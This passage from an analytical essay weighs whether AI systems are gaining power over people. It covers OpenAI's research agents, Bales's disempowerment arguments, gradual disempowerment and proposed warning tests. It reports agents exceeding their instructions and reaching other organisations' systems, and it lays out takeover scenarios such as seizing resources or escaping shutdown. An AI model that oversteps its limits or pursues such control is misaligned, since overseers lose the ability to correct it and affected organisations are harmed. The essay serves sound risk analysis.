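Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Suppose researchers gave the agents equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks. At the success rates above, the agents would complete 52% of them. If researchers then assigned four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any change in the agents.

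### Who gets their way

OpenAI has disclosed several cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, some of which affected other organisations' systems, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI заявила, что создала ИИ-стажера, способного самостоятельно проводить исследования*. The company paused some training after one of these cases while it strengthened its security, testing and monitoring, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports.

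By the conflict test, OpenAI's agents prevailed over its staff for a while on particular matters, but the staff prevailed on the larger matter of whether training continued. The organisations whose systems the agents entered were in a weaker position than OpenAI because they couldn't pause the training. The record includes only cases that somebody noticed, so if some agents exceed their instructions undetected, people prevail less often than it appears.

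A model's refusal is harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, so the researchers didn't get the result they wanted. If the models refused because Anthropic had trained them to avoid such tasks, the refusal is evidence of Anthropic's power over its customers. It would be evidence of the models' own power only if they had refused against Anthropic's wishes and Anthropic couldn't change this.

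People find it much harder to stop all AI development than to stop their own because, as with measles, nobody can make every party act. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. At about the same time, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In June, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*). Presumably they thought no existing body could do this.

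The repaired satisfaction test, which changes one want at a time, also rates OpenAI's staff as more powerful than their agents. The staff set priorities and decide whether to deploy a model, and Help Net Security reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. If an agent came to prefer a different research programme, the company would almost certainly continue its own.

Agents have more influence over details. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, attributed every central idea to people. One of them said that an idea for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had worked well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, suggested a change. The final model depended on that suggestion, although the researcher could have rejected it.

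The graded version of the removal test measures how much worse off people would be without AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. That is a lot of dependence on such a new tool, but it gives the agents little power as long as they can't threaten to stop working, just as bees can't threaten to stop pollinating. A company that supplies agents can threaten to cut off its customers, however, so much of the power from this dependence belongs to the supplier.

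AI systems depend on people far more than people depend on them. People did without AI agents until a few years ago, but AI systems need people to build chips, maintain data centres and keep the electricity on. People also control the money. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, so even an AI system that controlled all of one company's income would have less than 1% of the total. On each of these tests, organised groups of people are still more powerful than any publicly known AI system.

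### Whether intelligence brings power

People disagree about how long this will last, partly because they disagree about how much intelligence contributes to power. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because strategic reasoning matters much more in them than in the real world. A president gets things done mainly because millions of people regard the government as legitimate. AI systems are improving because companies train them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and skill at those tasks has little to do with gaining authority. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete other firms in ordinary markets, and doubts that a single AI system will outthink everyone.

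This is a good description of how people hold power today. Many politicians have advisers who are cleverer than they are but still take orders. Advisers do sometimes replace their leaders, and having been useful and trusted helps them do it. An AI system could gain authority in the same way if people gave it more and more decisions because it made them well.

AI may also reduce the need for human cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours points out that organisers of large projects have had to convince their workers that the work was good, or at least acceptable. A leader with a large AI workforce would have fewer people to convince. Similarly, a military coup normally fails if enough soldiers refuse to take part, but their refusal would matter much less if one person controlled the machines that did most of the fighting.

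According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki has described a future in which a handful of people do work that once required huge organisations, and has called the resulting concentration of power unprecedented in some ways. In this scenario, a small group of people using AI would gain power first. An AI system with its own goals could gain from the same change, but only if its copies worked together and people failed to stop them.

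Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to take much longer to change. For example, AI might find promising drugs in days, but testing them on patients takes years. They regard such delays as the starting point for reform. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

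Their argument is most convincing for uses of AI that need other people's consent. A hospital has to change its procedures before an AI system can treat patients, but an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to wait for anyone. Adoption can also be fast where the developers and users are the same people. OpenAI's researchers used 11 times as much agent labour in October as in May, according to Infobae.

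*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. In a later keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that this view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a discontinuity will occur.

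The TasteVal results make runaway progress look more likely, but with large qualifications. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an existing forecasting model and assumed that the recent trend would continue. The model's probability that better research judgment alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that skill at eight easily checked tasks carries over to all frontier research, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

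Weinstein-Raun claims that AI will not pose existential risks until agents match the best human groups at strategy, and that it probably will soon afterwards. If the claim is about an AI system defeating a united humanity, the first part is almost true by definition, because a system weaker than the best human groups should lose to them if they notice the danger and cooperate. But opponents don't always cooperate. Cortés defeated the Aztecs partly because their neighbours sided with him.

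A less capable system might also do enormous damage without being able to take control. Sotala's idea of a major strategic advantage is based on this possibility. So although Weinstein-Raun's threshold is a useful warning sign, the period before it may not be safe.

The public evidence doesn't show how far away the threshold is. AI systems forecast almost as well as the best people and are better than unaided experts at designing easily checked experiments. These results don't measure how well AI systems build coalitions or carry out a plan over several years while opponents try to stop them, and those abilities matter at least as much.

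### Whether AI's gain must be people's loss

Even if AI systems become very powerful, it doesn't follow that people will become less powerful. Bales examines a simple argument that they would:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore others, probably including people, will lose it.

The argument uses "power" in two senses. The first premise is true of illegitimate power-over, while the second is about power-to, which AI systems might seek because it helps with almost any goal. The conclusion doesn't follow, because one party can gain power-to without another losing any.

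Bales then develops two better arguments. One is that AI systems might use their abilities to get power over people, either to use human labour or to stop people from switching them off or building rivals. This argument applies only to systems whose capabilities fall in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak can't control people, while one that is strong enough may not need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Similarly, people could probably force some ants to work for them, but have no reason to.

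Force also has to work better than trade. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people could use other AI systems to defend themselves. Paying people for their work might be cheaper and safer. Trade can still create dependence, but showing that this amounts to disempowerment would take a further argument.

In the second argument, AI systems might leave people without what they need by acquiring or using resources, even without controlling anyone. People usually harm ants this way, for example by building over a nest.

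How much people would lose depends largely on how ambitious the systems' goals are. A system whose only goal is to give good advice about one share purchase in the next minute needs very little. One that is trying to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more resources and has a reason to remove even small threats. The table shows how each kind of loss could happen.

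| Loss | Through power over people | Through control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Domination: being subject to illegitimate power | AI systems direct or restrain people for their own ends | AI systems use their resources to gain power over people |
| Incapacitation: losing the ability to build a decent life | AI systems demand so much work, or impose so many restrictions, that people can't live as they want | AI systems take the land, energy or materials that people need |
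| Disenfranchisement: losing influence over civilisation | AI systems control people so that civilisation serves the systems' goals | AI systems take nearly everything, or leave people the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy |

In the last case, people might live well on Earth, and even govern themselves, but have no say in what happened anywhere else. Bales suggests that AI systems might accept this arrangement even if they cared nothing for people, as long as people had weapons destructive enough to make taking the Earth too risky.

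Radical disempowerment requires much stronger assumptions than a modest loss of influence. To take nearly all resources, AI systems would need goals with almost no limit, enough capability to overcome human resistance, and a reason to prefer seizure to cooperation. Bales lists ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment depends on. Besides these conditions, the list includes the claims that people will fail to give the systems goals compatible with human flourishing, that the systems will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily give them a great deal of power.

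A conclusion that depends on several plausible claims can still be doubtful. If all ten claims had to be true, and each independently had an 80% chance, the chance of radical disempowerment would be about 11%. This calculation is too simple, because Bales doesn't think all ten are necessary, and some make others more likely. Bales considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative.

The evidence from 2026 supports some of the claims more than others. AI systems have become more capable at several relevant tasks, and OpenAI's researchers are giving them more work. We can't tell from either fact whether future systems will have unlimited goals. The cases where agents exceeded their instructions give us reason to doubt that developers fully control their systems' behaviour, but an agent can exceed its instructions while pursuing a limited goal.

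### Losing influence without losing a contest

Bales mostly sets aside the possibility that many AI systems with modest goals could together disempower people without any system trying to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar possibility, arguing that even gradual improvements in AI, with no coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power, could eventually leave people with very little influence.

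On this argument, institutions have needed people as workers, taxpayers, decision-makers and artists, and this need has encouraged them to treat people well. If AI does these jobs better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms to replace people. Those firms grow richer and use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people. AI may also shape what people believe and want, making it harder for them to organise against the change.

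Suppose workers' taxes provide 80% of a government's revenue. If a quarter of them stop work and pay no tax, the government loses 20% of its revenue, which gives it a strong reason to listen. If AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue and workers only 10%, the same strike reduces revenue by 2.5%. The workers have lost much of their ability to make the government listen, even though they still have the vote, may be receiving generous benefits, and have not been defeated in a conflict.

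The basic conflict test would miss this change because there was no conflict. The simple satisfaction test might show an improvement if the benefits were generous. The repaired version could detect the loss, because policy would no longer change if workers came to want something else, such as slower automation. Repeating the test with a hypothetical hostile government could reveal the loss earlier, while the actual government was still generous.

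People have sources of influence other than economic usefulness, which is one weakness of the argument. Pensioners pay less tax than workers in many countries, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, although it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that institutions can provide stability, but it is less reassuring for countries where elections are already weak.

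It is also unclear who would gain the influence that most people lost. It might go to the owners of AI companies, and then humans as a whole would not have lost power to AI. Or it might go to nobody in particular. An owner who wanted to keep human managers might have to replace them with AI to stay in business, and would then have less control than one would expect from their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

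*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also discusses one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which AI weakens economic and political systems until they are more likely to collapse. This danger is different from people losing influence, because a society could become fragile while people still ran it, or be very stable while they had almost no say.

A person can also keep formal control after losing real control. A manager who has to review 480 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has one minute for each and may approve nearly all of them. To find out whether the manager has any real influence, the firm could secretly include some bad decisions and count how many the manager rejects. If the manager rejects almost none of them, the AI system is effectively making the decisions, even though the firm's rules give a person the final say.

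### Signs of a shift in power

Some signs would be conclusive but would come too late for people to act on them. One example is a failed attempt by a major government to shut down a hostile AI system. Kokotajlo argued that control could shift before growth in world output accelerates, so faster growth might also come too late to serve as a warning.

People can produce better evidence by running tests while they are still in charge. For example, a company could switch off its AI agents for a day and measure how much work its staff could still do. If the company refused because even one day would be too expensive, that would also be a sign of dependence. A single sign could have an innocent explanation, so several together would be stronger evidence.

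| Test | Agents compared | Sign that may leave time to act | Sign that probably comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI agents and the best human teams using AI they control | Agents given their own budgets do better in long, open-ended contests against people | Agents' plans succeed and nobody can work out how |
| Satisfaction, changing one want at a time | Voters and a government funded mostly by AI companies | Policy stops responding when voters change their minds | Voters no longer want anything the government would refuse |
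| Conflict | A company's staff and its fleet of agents | Staff try to withdraw an agent's access and fail, or keep a faulty agent because too much depends on it | Agents openly defeat a government's attempt to shut them down |
| Removal, in its graded form | Organisations and the agents that cause them trouble | The cost of halving the damage rises every year | Organisations can't survive without the agents that harm them |
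| What a person can guarantee | A person and an AI adviser | People catch fewer planted errors and do worse when the adviser is off | Nobody is left who can check the advice |
| Resources | AI systems and everyone else | AI systems hold growing amounts of money or computing power that no person can redirect | AI systems can run and expand their own power stations and chip factories without people |
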